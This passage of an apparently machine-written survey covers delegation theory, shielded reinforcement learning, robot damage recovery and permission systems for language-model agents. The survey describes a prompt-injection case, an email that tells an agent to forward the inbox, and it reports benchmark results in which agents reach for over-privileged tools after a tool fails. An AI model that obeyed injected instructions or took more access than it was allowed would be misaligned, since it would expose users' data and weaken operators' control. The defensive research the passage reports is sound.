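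$$0.6 \times 0.04 + \int_{0.6}^{1} (0.8 - \theta)^2 \, d\theta = 0.024 + 0.0053 \approx 0.029.$$

The cap therefore removes about a quarter of the loss. For a bias $b$ of up to 0.5, the same calculation gives a reduction in loss of $\tfrac{4}{3}b^3$, so halving the bias divides the reduction by eight. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is no better than the single fixed detour.

### Adding an emergency

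Now suppose a motor fails and the right detour is 1.5, far enough to reach an empty field. The operator set the cap without considering this case.

| Rule | Ordinary loss | Loss in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| Cap at 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.49 |
| Fixed detour of 0.5 | 0.083 | 1.00 |

The free drone flies to 1.7, which is 0.2 too far as usual. The capped drone stops at 0.8, an error of 0.7. If a share $p$ of all cases are emergencies, the cap breaks even when its savings in ordinary cases equal its extra losses in emergencies:

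$$(1 - p)(0.0400 - 0.0293) = p\,(0.49 - 0.04), \qquad \text{so } p = \frac{0.0107}{0.4607} \approx 0.023.$$

Full freedom is better above about 2.3%. This threshold drops to about 0.4% with a bias of 0.1 and the best cap for that bias, and rises to about 12% with a bias of 0.4.

An emergency rate of 2.3% would be extremely high for a commercial drone, which seems to favour the cap, but the example also assumes a mild emergency. If only one case in a million is an emergency, the cap does more harm than good once it adds a loss of more than about 10,700 to each emergency. That is some 270,000 times the loss from an ordinary overshoot, a plausible ratio if the overshoot is a slightly long detour and the emergency ends with a drone falling on an occupied house.

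The calculation so far assumes that the drone judges emergencies as accurately as it judges gusts of wind. If it overshoots by more in emergencies, freedom helps less in them and the break-even share rises.

| Overshoot in the emergency | Loss with full freedom | Break-even share of emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 3.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 7.6% |
| 0.7 or more | 0.49 or more | None: the cap is at least as good at any share |

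False alarms matter even more. If the free drone wrongly detects a motor failure, or an attacker tricks it into detecting one, it flies to 1.7 on an ordinary day and its average loss is about 1.52. The cap would have held it at 0.8, with an average loss of 0.17. The extra loss from one false alarm therefore cancels the free drone's advantage over the capped one in three real emergencies. If 1% of cases are false alarms, real emergencies must exceed about 5.2% of cases before the free drone does better overall.

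An operator who had anticipated the motor failure could do better than either rule by keeping the cap at 0.8 and also permitting a detour of exactly 1.6. On an ordinary day the drone's preferred detour is never more than 1.2, which is no closer to 1.6 than to 0.8, so it has no reason to use the extra option. In the emergency its preferred detour is 1.7, so it takes 1.6, for a loss of only 0.01. Adding a drastic option that is unattractive in normal conditions can therefore keep losses small in an emergency, but someone has to know roughly where to set it.

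### Escape clauses

If the operator cannot list the emergency actions in advance, they could instead judge requests as they arise. Halac and Yared study a cap with an *escape clause*. The agent may do anything up to the cap, or it may ask the principal to verify the situation. Verification takes resources but reveals the truth. If the need is large enough, the agent takes the action that is right for the principal. If it is not, the principal penalises the request, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate.

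In the drone example, let each check cost $\varphi$, and let the operator approve only detours that really need to exceed 1. An emergency then costs $\varphi$, because the drone flies exactly the right detour after the check. The clause beats the bare cap whenever $\varphi$ is below 0.49, however rare emergencies are. To beat full freedom as well, the check must be cheaper still if emergencies are common. When 5% of cases are emergencies, the condition is

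$$0.95 \times 0.0293 + 0.05\,\varphi < 0.04, \qquad \text{so } \varphi < 0.24.$$

At 10% the limit falls to about 0.14, because frequent emergencies require many checks and the savings on ordinary flights cover a smaller share of their cost.

Halac and Yared prove that if any checking is worthwhile and its cost is low enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. Checking every case is never best, because the principal can always save on checking by letting the agent take the most modest action unchecked. The clause also restrains agents that never use it, because the principal can accommodate large needs without raising the cap for everyone.

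At intermediate checking costs, it may be best to check only middle-sized requests and let the largest go through unchecked. This saves checks on the largest requests while still stopping agents with small needs from claiming medium ones. The principal must commit in advance to some bad outcomes, including spending that it knows to be excessive once it has checked. Few safety managers could keep such a promise. Halac and Yared show that if the principal can revise the permitted set after seeing the result of a check, the cap with an escape clause is again the best rule whenever checking is worthwhile.

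They assume that checks never err and leave imperfect checks to future work, but the drone example illustrates how errors could matter. Suppose a check costs 0.05 and wrongly refuses one real emergency in five, which leaves the drone at the cap. The average cost of an emergency is then $0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.49$, or about 0.15. Checking still does better than full freedom if 5% of cases are emergencies, but not if 10% are.

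Delay has a similar effect. If the check takes longer than the drone can stay in the air, the operator pays for the check and still suffers the loss under the cap. The clause therefore works best for decisions that can wait.

The wording of the clause also matters. Halac and Yared cite Germany's fiscal rule, which before 2010 allowed extra borrowing after a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later version names natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and requires parliament's approval. In any field, a precise trigger for an emergency exception is harder to abuse but more likely to omit the next emergency.

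### What the agent knows and wants

The standard model assumes that the agent knows exactly which action is right and then adds a known bias. Both assumptions are doubtful for a learning system in an unfamiliar situation.

Ball and Gao relax the first assumption. In their model, the agent does not initially know the right action and must make an effort to learn it. An agent with little control over the decision has little reason to make that effort, so a tight limit can leave the principal with a less informed agent. Similarly, a drone company whose aircraft may never land away from a pad has little reason to pay for sensors that can distinguish a lawn from a pond. The aircraft will then be poorly equipped to land elsewhere when it needs to.

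However, less freedom can encourage learning. In Ball and Gao's model, when the bias is small, the best permitted set leaves out the action an uninformed agent would choose, along with those close to it. Guessing then becomes unattractive, and the agent investigates. This might mean forbidding the drone to hover and wait when it is unsure, so that it has to examine the ground. The idea is risky in an emergency, when the investigation may fail and hovering may be the least bad option.

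Bergemann and colleagues relax the second assumption. In their model, the developer knows neither the AI's bias nor its abilities, and a capable AI can pretend to be less capable. If more capable systems are also less biased, the developer can use evaluations to match permissions to each system and do as well as if it knew everything. If more capable systems are more biased, evaluations don't help, and the developer does best by offering every system the same set of permitted actions. *Friend or Foe* (2025) also assumes that the AI's alignment is unknown, and studies how a designer can structure an AI's information and discretion to limit the harm a misaligned AI could do.

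### Actions and emergencies that nobody listed

In all these models, except where an agent conceals its abilities, the principal can list every available action. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who is unaware of some actions. The wording of the rule then matters. "Land only on these pads" and "never land on roads, roofs or water" are equivalent if the map contains only pads, roads, roofs and water. If the operator forgot about sports fields, the first rule forbids landing on them and the second allows it. The second rule would save the drone with the dead motor, but it would also allow every harmful landing that the operator forgot to rule out.

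Auster and Pavoni show that an agent that knows more options than its principal gains by mentioning extreme options and hiding moderate ones near the cap. Under their formula, the agent in the worked example would hide every action between about 0.63 and 0.97. From the remaining actions, the principal would permit 0.97 as the nearest substitute for a cap at 0.8, and the ordinary loss would rise from 0.029 to 0.036. An operator who asks a language model to draft its own list of permissions would face the same risk if the model's aims differed from the operator's.

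Auster and Pavoni's remedy is a clause that lets the agent propose unlisted actions once it has seen the situation. The principal still approves or rejects each proposal. For a given initial list, they find conditions under which the clause always benefits the principal. However, the agent may disclose fewer options at the start and reveal the others only when they suit it. The clause would let the drone propose the field, but it would help only if the principal can answer in time.

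Their principal is unaware of some actions but can still assign probabilities to situations. Usually nobody can assign a probability to an unforeseen emergency, so nobody can say whether its share is above or below 2.3%. Carrasco and Moreira (2013), in *Robust decision-making*, consider a principal who cannot assign probabilities and therefore plans for the worst case. If the bias is constant and there is no upper limit on what the situation may require, the principal does best by giving the agent full freedom. In the example, a free drone loses 0.04 however extreme the emergency, while a capped drone's loss grows without limit as emergencies become more extreme.

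This is the strongest theoretical argument for leaving an agent unrestricted, but few operators would accept its premises. Planning for the worst case ignores what they know about how often failures happen. An operator who cannot say whether a motor fails once in ten thousand flights or once in a million still knows that it is not once in ten. The assumption of constant bias is even harder to accept, because it means that the drone is never more than 0.2 from the right answer, however strange the situation. When Carrasco and Moreira let the bias grow with the state, neither full freedom nor any other fixed set of permitted actions is optimal. The best rule is then partly random, and its average decision lies between what the principal wants and what the agent wants. For an operator who cannot put a probability on the emergency, the case for freedom therefore depends on how fast the drone's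 errors grow as conditions move away from those it was trained on.

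## Experiments on shielded controllers and on robots that recover from damage

Researchers cannot work out from theory how quickly an agent's errors grow as conditions become unfamiliar, so they have to measure it. Some test shielded learning agents and record safety violations and reward. Others break parts of a robot and measure how much of its ability it regains.

### Recoverable states

Many recent shields for robots depend on a backup policy. Before each step, the shield must check whether the backup could still return the system to safety after the agent's proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) calls a state *recoverable* if the agent can take its proposed action once and the backup can then bring the system to a secure region within $N$ steps (the *recovery horizon*), with no violation on the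 way. The secure region is a set of states in which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely.

For a drone, the backup might be to brake, and the secure region might be all states in which the drone hovers motionless, clear of walls. The shield lets the drone fly forward for one more step if it could still stop in time afterwards, and otherwise makes it brake immediately.

A short recovery horizon makes the shield intervene more often. Suppose the drone needs 30 steps to stop from full speed. With a horizon of 20, the check ends while the drone is still moving, so the shield forbids full speed even in open air. With a horizon of 40, it allows full speed wherever there is room. Once the backup has enough time, extra steps change little but add computing time. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, Goodall's check took about 0.7 seconds with a horizon of 5 and 6.5 seconds with a horizon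 of 100.

Goodall's shield must be given the backup policy and its secure region in advance, but it uses a *Gaussian process* to learn how the system moves. This statistical method predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The shield projects this uncertainty forward along the rescue path and permits the agent's action only if every likely state on the path is safe and every likely final state is inside the secure region.

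### Safety and reward in ordinary conditions

Goodall tested the method on ten simulated tasks, with five runs of each. Two of the comparison methods, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian, build a limit on violations into the training objective instead of blocking actions. Another, dynamic model predictive shielding, is a shield that needs an exact model of the environment. The table gives the return (total reward per episode) and the probability of staying safe at the end of training, in that order.

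| Task | Goodall's shield | Dynamic model predictive shielding | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole | 30.7; 1.000 | 65.1; 1.000 | 152.0; 0.980 | 171.0; 0.811 |
| Driving an underpowered car uphill | 91.3; 1.000 | 81.2; 1.000 | −30.4; 0.995 | 73.2; 0.884 |
| Steering around an obstacle | 22.9; 1.000 | 20.2; 1.000 | 15.3; 0.939 | 34.2; 0.000 |
| Hopping on one leg | 1,000; 1.000 | 1,000; 1.000 | 1,005; 0.976 | 624; 0.000 |

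The amount of reward lost to perfect safety varies widely by task. On the cart task, CPO got about five times as much reward as Goodall's shield but dropped the pole in about 2% of cases. On the car task, the shield got the most reward and never failed. The comparison is not quite even, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup policy, while dynamic model predictive shielding ran without the noise and disturbances that Goodall's method handled.

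The perfect scores are from the end of training. Early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its own uncertainty, the shield allowed some violations. The agent itself never became safe, and it still broke the rules in pursuit of reward when Goodall switched the shield off after training.

In the hopping robot experiment, the shield achieved perfect safety by preventing the robot from doing its task. The backup controller could hold the robot upright only in a tiny range of postures, so the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable and intervened at every step. The robot scored one point for each of the 1,000 steps it stayed upright and almost nothing for moving forward. Safety scores alone would not distinguish this shield from an equally safe one that let the robot hop.

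Shields can also raise reward. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a small grid world where an opponent patrols and tries to catch them. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent and its reward stayed low. In a second world, with slippery tiles beside lava, the unshielded agent learned the task but kept falling into the lava. An agent that learns by trial and error wastes many trials on bad options, so removing those options can speed up learning as well as prevent harm.

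### Backup policies that block the task

In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues studied why safe agents get stuck. The standard method, model predictive shielding, simulates the agent's proposed action and hands control to a backup controller if the result would be unrecoverable. The backup doesn't take the task into account, so when a robot heads for an obstacle, the backup stops it, although steering around might be just as safe.

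They measure the loss as *recovery regret*. In each state where the backup takes over, this is the best return still available minus the best return available after the backup's action, averaged over how often the agent visits such states. To reduce it, they replace the backup's action with the first step of a short plan:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_n}\ \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i R(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n), \qquad \text{with every } s_i \text{ recoverable.}$$

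Here $R$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. $Q$ is the agent's estimate of the reward it will receive after the plan ends. The planner looks five steps ahead and considers only states from which the old backup could still rescue the robot. If it finds no plan, the old backup takes over.

The researchers compared the two shields on 13 tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. The planning shield intervened 76% less often than the standard one, and its returns were 29% higher. The difference was largest in a task where the robot must pass through narrow gaps in two thick rotating walls. There the standard shield intervened about 240 times per episode and the average return was −0.9, compared with about 24 interventions and a return of 13.0 for the planning shield. The standard shield's backup controller kept pushing the robot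 back from the first gap, so the agent never learned what lay beyond it. In many tasks the standard shield intervened more often as training went on, because the agent had learned to head straight for the goal.

Agents without a shield also did badly in these tasks. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and a third method earned negative returns in all eight tasks, because heavy penalties for collisions taught them to stay away from both the obstacles and the goal. Removing a software block on an action therefore does not guarantee that an agent will use it, since training can discourage the action just as thoroughly.

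In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found the same difficulty with penalties. Their shield stops a robot when a collision is possible, but sudden braking is uncomfortable for people nearby and hard on the machine, and restarting takes time. A penalty of 0.01 for each intervention did not affect how often the agent relied on the shield. A penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid interventions above all else, and its performance dropped sharply. They had more success by checking early whether the agent's intended movement would require an emergency stop and, if so, replacing it with a nearby or randomly chosen movement that would not. Their robots had few emergency stops and no safety violations.

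For the drone with a dead motor, a planner would help only if the software counted the sports field as a place where the backup could end safely. If the software recognises only marked pads as safe, the planner will look for a better route to a pad. Planning also takes time. Banerjee and colleagues' planner needed an average of 0.4 seconds per step, although they expect faster code to cut this considerably.

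### Learning the backup policy

A weak, hand-designed backup hampered Goodall's hopping robot. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead has the agent learn a backup by trial and error. The system trains two policies at once, one to earn reward and a backup to minimise the probability of a violation. The shield lets the first policy act as long as the backup could still keep the risk below a limit. As the backup improves, more states become recoverable and the shield blocks fewer actions.

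RECREG also handles rules about sequences of events. In the game *Seaquest*, for example, the player's submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG earned higher returns in this game than the other safety methods compared and kept violations low. On smaller tasks, it met its safety target in almost every case, and most of the exceptions were in the larger of these environments.

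Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with the 2025 shield that adds a risk budget to the state. That shield is more flexible in theory, but dividing the budget gives the agent many more choices to learn about, and the shield scored lower than RECREG on all four tasks. In a bridge-crossing task, RECREG scored 1.000 with perfect safety, while the other shield scored 0.933 and stayed safe 97.8% of the time. In a media-streaming task, however, RECREG reached a safety probability of 0.951, below the target of 0.96, while the other shield reached 0.990.

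When RECREG has to learn how the environment behaves, its statistical guarantee requires a great deal of experience. The agent must try every action in every state a number of times proportional to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S|,$$

multiplied by a logarithmic factor. $H$ is the number of steps within which danger shows itself, $\varepsilon'$ is the tolerated error and $|S|$ is the number of states. With 100 states, a horizon of 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to 100 million before constants and the logarithm. Practical performance needs far less data, as the experiments show.

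### Safety against exploration

Brorholt and colleagues tested how an overcautious shield affects the exploration that the shield needs to improve. They used five simulated environments, repeated each configuration 100 times and updated the shield's probability estimates as the agent gathered data.

At first the shield could not distinguish actions known to be risky from actions it had little data on, and it blocked both. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick an action at random. Without this exception, the agent tended to stop exploring as soon as the shield had allowed one route, and in two of the five environments it missed routes with higher rewards.

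A cautious shield sometimes failed to improve safety. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent settled early on a mediocre route and flew it so often that the shield's estimates for it became precise. The shield still rated the alternatives as dangerous because the agent had hardly tried them, so it kept the agent on the familiar route, although a safer one may have existed. The final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes. Shields that were more optimistic about the risk of unfamiliar actions did better in this task.

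In three of the environments, the agent's reward also fell when the researchers updated the shield, and it recovered only as the agent adjusted to the new set of permitted actions. If an operator unlocks extra actions during an emergency, an agent that has never practised with them is likely to perform worse at first too.

Brorholt and colleagues also varied the *lookahead*, which is how far ahead their shield checked for violations. With a longer lookahead, the shield permits fewer actions because it detects more possible accidents. A longer recovery horizon has the opposite effect because it gives the backup more time to reach safety. In one environment, the agent earns reward by passing checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in.

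| Lookahead (steps) | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Going from 100 to 200 steps removed most of the remaining reward and prevented an accident in only about one episode in 40. That is worthwhile only if the accident is bad enough, which the experiment cannot determine.

### A change missing from the model

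None of these tests contains an emergency that the shield's model rules out. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically from the environment, so the two always match. Banerjee and colleagues assume a perfect model. The shields of Goodall, of Goodall and Belardinelli, and of Brorholt and colleagues start with poor estimates but learn in the same unchanging environment where the researchers test them. Thumm and colleagues allow for every path an obstacle might take within limits they set beforehand.

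*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing an unmodelled emergency. A robot learns to cross a frozen lake, represented as a grid, without falling into holes. During training, each move takes it one tile. The researchers then change the physics so that each move takes it two tiles in the same direction. A standard shield still predicts one-tile moves, so it starts letting the robot fall into holes. It improves only after some episodes, once its model has learned the new physics.

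The remedy is to compare the predicted position with the actual one after every move. If the two differ, the shield marks a forbidden buffer around each hole, with a width proportional to the error. Meanwhile it collects data and retrains its model. It removes the buffer once the predictions have been correct for a set number of steps. This method led to about a tenth as many violations as the shield alone.

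The method can fail on the first move after the physics changes, because it adds the buffer only after a wrong prediction. A robot two tiles from a hole at that point can slide straight in. The researchers also knew in advance what kind of change would occur, and they gave the shield the locations of the holes. The change, an extra tile per move, is easy to detect and doesn't move the holes.

The drone has a more serious problem because its software classifies all unsurveyed ground as unsafe. If the drone detected that it was flying strangely and widened the margin around every unsafe place, it would keep even further from the sports field. Extra caution helps when the predictions are wrong and the list of unsafe places is right, but it makes errors in the list worse.

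### Robots that find another way to walk

The best-known evidence for keeping many options open comes from a walking robot. For their 2015 paper *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret damaged a six-legged robot and let it search for a gait that still worked, without specifying which part was broken.

Before any damage occurs, an algorithm called MAP-Elites searches for gaits in a simulation of the intact robot. It sorts them by how much of the time each of the six legs touches the ground. With five levels for each leg, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible combinations, and the algorithm keeps the fastest gait it has found for each one. To find new gaits, it repeatedly picks a stored gait, alters it slightly and simulates the result. After about two weeks of computing, it had stored some 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

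When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it tries the most promising gait for a few seconds and measures its speed. It then revises its predictions for similar gaits. If $P(x)$ is the simulated speed of gait $x$, and the robot has tried gait $x_1$ and measured speed $y_1$, the revised prediction, ignoring measurement error, is

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,x_1)\,\bigl[\,y_1 - P(x_1)\,\bigr].$$

The factor $k$ runs from 0 for unrelated gaits to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a gait reached 0.30 metres per second in simulation, but the damaged robot manages only 0.05. The predicted speed of a similar gait, with a simulated speed of 0.28 and $k = 0.8$, then drops to 0.08. The prediction for a very different gait, with a simulated speed of 0.25 and $k = 0.1$, drops only to 0.225, so the robot tries that one next. The selection rule also slightly favours gaits whose speed is uncertain. The search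 stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait.

The researchers tested the robot with five kinds of damage: one leg shortened, one unpowered, one missing, two missing, and one with a makeshift repair. With lost or weakened legs, the robot's standard gait slowed from about 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. After searching its repertoire, it walked at more than 0.15 metres per second, three to seven times as fast as the standard gait with the same damage. Recovery took less than two minutes. The method also worked on a robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, with its joints broken in 14 ways.

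This result is evidence that having a variety of actions available helps a robot recover from damage, which fits Ashby's law of requisite variety. The simulation contained no broken legs, so the model did not cover these faults, just as it would not cover an unforeseen emergency. A robot with only its standard gait would have been almost unable to move.

This result does not support unlimited freedom, however, because the repertoire is itself a restricted action space. A controller with 36 adjustable settings can produce an enormous number of movements, most of them useless, and the algorithm kept one good gait of each type. When the researchers searched the raw settings without the repertoire, the robot regained much less speed in the same number of trials. The designers succeeded by choosing a small set of varied options, without trying to guess which faults would occur.

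### Later work on damage recovery

In the 2015 experiments, people had to put the robot back in its starting place between trials. Konstantinos Chatzilygeroudis, Vassilis Vassiliades and Mouret removed that step in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2018). Their damaged robot kept learning as it walked towards a series of targets and planned around obstacles. It recovered, without human help, most of its ability to move around. In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2023), Maxime Allard and colleagues used a method that builds complex movements from simpler stored ones. In the hardest maze tests, their physical robot needed 43% fewer actions with this method than with the best earlier one.

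*LocoFormer* (2025) does not use a stored repertoire. Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal trained one neural network on a huge variety of simulated robot bodies and gave it a memory long enough to span several attempts. The network could control legged and wheeled robots it had never encountered, and it coped with motor failures and changes in weight. In extreme cases it fell in its first attempts and used that experience to move better in later ones. Because the training bodies varied so much, a robot with a dead motor may not have differed much from them. That is useful in practice, but it makes the result weaker evidence about faults that nobody anticipated.

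### What a joint test would need

The shield experiments measure the harm avoided in situations the model covers, so they mostly leave out unforeseen events. The damage experiments measure how much function a robot regains after a fault missing from its model, but they leave out most of the danger. Neither result carries over easily to the drone with a dead motor. A six-legged robot that stumbles with a bad gait can try another, but a drone over a suburb may get only one attempt, and if it is losing height it has far less than two minutes to search.

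One small study, *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), combined the two. Vaios Papaspyros and colleagues added safety limits to the 2015 search and tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that was damaged and had to crawl. The limited search produced fewer unsafe trials than the original and faster crawling within the safe range. This suggests that restrictions can help recovery as well as hinder it. But the researchers chose limits that suited a damaged robot. Nobody tested a damaged robot with limits written for a healthy one, which is the drone's situation.

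Testing that situation would require a shield whose designers do not know which faults are coming, so a separate team could pick the faults and keep them secret until the shield was finished. The simulation would have to end at the first crash, with no reset, and computing time would have to count against the time available. Researchers could then run the same agent with no shield, with the original shield, and with a shield that allows a small set of emergency manoeuvres when the aircraft stops behaving as predicted. Most flights should be ordinary, and some of these should include false alarms, which can cancel the benefit of extra freedom.

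The test should also measure false blocks directly, which none of these studies does. In a simulation, researchers can save the state at each intervention and run it forward twice, once with the blocked action and once with the shield's replacement. They could then count how many accidents the shield prevented and how many it caused, separately for ordinary flights and for flights with faults.

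## Experiments on language-model agents and their tools

A language-model agent affects the outside world only by calling tools, so the software around it can log every action the agent attempts and every action the software blocks. This makes it easier to count the actions the software wrongly blocks than it is on a robot.

### Narrowing access by tool, argument, data and time

A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a payment tool with a recipient and an amount. The agent's action space is every combination of tool and arguments that the surrounding software accepts. An operator can narrow this space by withholding a tool, so an agent that only summarises email might not get the payment tool. The operator can also limit a tool's arguments, perhaps to payments under £100, restrict which records a tool can reach, or make a permission expire when the task ends or after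 a few minutes.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) compares two versions of a hotel reservations tool. In one, the agent specifies which hotel's bookings it wants, and the server checks that the user has access to that hotel. An agent working for someone who manages several hotels could still open the wrong hotel's records. The other version has no field for the hotel, so the agent cannot request a different one. This prevents the mistake, but it also stops the agent from checking a sister hotel's bookings if a flood forces guests to move.

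### How Progent writes and enforces permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new list of permissions for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first, Progent only lets the agent search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so a language model proposes permission to read emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the permission to messages addressed to that name. One of the recent emails contains a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has planted in material the agent will read, in this case to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the agent's attempt to forward the inbox and returns an error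 that explains why. The agent then goes on to post the summary.

The language model only proposes rules. Ordinary code checks each tool call against them and blocks any call that no rule permits. Write $A(P)$ for the set of calls that a list of rules $P$ permits. A new list $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that it permits nothing the old list blocked. A logic solver checks this condition. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, from a person or from a setting that the user chose beforehand. In the tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

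Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 79.4% to 76.3% without attacks, but raised it from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack. The rise was probably because blocking the attacker's action sent the agent back to its task. Counting completed tasks alone, the gain would outweigh the loss only if attacks affected more than about 30% of tasks, but this count leaves out the harm attacks do, and a stolen inbox is usually far more harmful than an unfinished summary.

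In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing, and the low rate of successful attacks mainly reflects how well the language model wrote the rules. When the researchers kept the first list of rules unchanged for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Denying every expansion gave the lowest rate of any automatic setting, and a careful human reviewer reduced the rate to zero. An agent in an unforeseen emergency would probably need an expansion. Automatic denial would block it, and a human reviewer might approve it too late.

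### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Progent applies its rules to each call separately. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from Google whose rules depend on what the agent has already done. If a user asks for a refund to whoever sent them money last week, Sapien makes the agent read the transaction history first. It then allows a payment only to a sender listed there and only for an amount listed there.

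To test the rules on their own, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. Sapien's rules still ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83–87% for a plain list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, Sapien's rules ruled out 65% of attacks for one model, and the list ruled out 32%. Agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model.

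Many of those losses were false blocks. Sapien's language model writes the rules before the agent has read any data, so the rules rely on assumptions about what the data will look like. In one case, the rule required a booking at the "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In other cases, the rules left out a tool the agent needed to look something up.

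*AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that change as the agent works. With most of these defences, agents had completed more than 50% of tasks on AgentDojo. On the new tasks, agents using any of the defences built around GPT-4o completed far fewer than the undefended agent, largely because the defences blocked too much. Good results on short, predictable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how a defence would perform in an emergency.

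*TACT-Bench* (2026) directly counts how often checkers block the changes that agents attempt. One checker, which read the written policy and the whole conversation, blocked 18–38% of the changes attempted for honest users. Some of those blocks were correct, but the share of honest requests that succeeded fell for all six assistants, by about six percentage points on average. A tool-specific checker blocked at most 6% of such changes, and success rose for five of the six assistants. However, it also blocked only 5–25% of the changes that agents attempted under attack, compared with 21–58% for the first checker.

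False blocks can also come from two restrictions that don't match. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that wrongly blocked six of 54 harmless tasks. Its permission gate approved all six, and an engineer reading the gate's rules would have expected them to go through. But the sandbox, an isolated area where the agent's commands run, allowed changes in fewer folders than the gate did, so it blocked the tasks.

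### Agents that choose more power than they need

Enforcement limits what an agent can do, but the agent still chooses among the remaining tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested those choices with the benchmark ToolPrivBench. To answer a question about a user's calendar, for example, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also opens the user's emails and files. Each of the 544 scenarios offers three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, and any one of the six can complete the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this and removed scenarios in which a low-privilege tool could not complete the task.

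The researchers also made low-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. They counted an overreach whenever the agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still had a low-privilege tool to try. Six of the 11 models overreached in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

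Failures made overreach more common. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool straight away in five scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, so about nine in ten of its overreaches followed a failure. Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

In an emergency, an agent should turn to a stronger tool if the weaker ones really are broken, but in ToolPrivBench they never are. After a single connection error, an agent can't be sure whether the fault will last, but it can usually retry easily. The results show that many agents escalate before retrying, but not how well an agent would judge a lasting fault.

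General safety training did not reliably reduce overreach. One method cut a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's overreach rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues then trained models specifically to prefer low-privilege tools and to escalate only as a last resort. Overreach by Qwen3-8B fell to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. A low-privilege tool was always sufficient in the training scenarios too, so the model never practised recognising when one was insufficient.

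### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

An easier remedy is to label each tool with its level of privilege. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this on eight models with the same 544 scenarios in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. A tool that uses the normal personnel process carries the label "write, cost 3/10", and one that edits the database directly carries "administer, cost 8/10". The first call to each low-privilege tool fails, and any later call to it succeeds.

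The researchers compared the labels with a written instruction to use the least powerful tool and, after a failure, to retry or try similar tools. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B. When given both the labels and the instruction, this model had the largest increase of any model in the share of scenarios finished without a high-privilege tool.

| Help given to the agent | Used a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one | Used a high-privilege tool at any point | Finished without a high-privilege tool |
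|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
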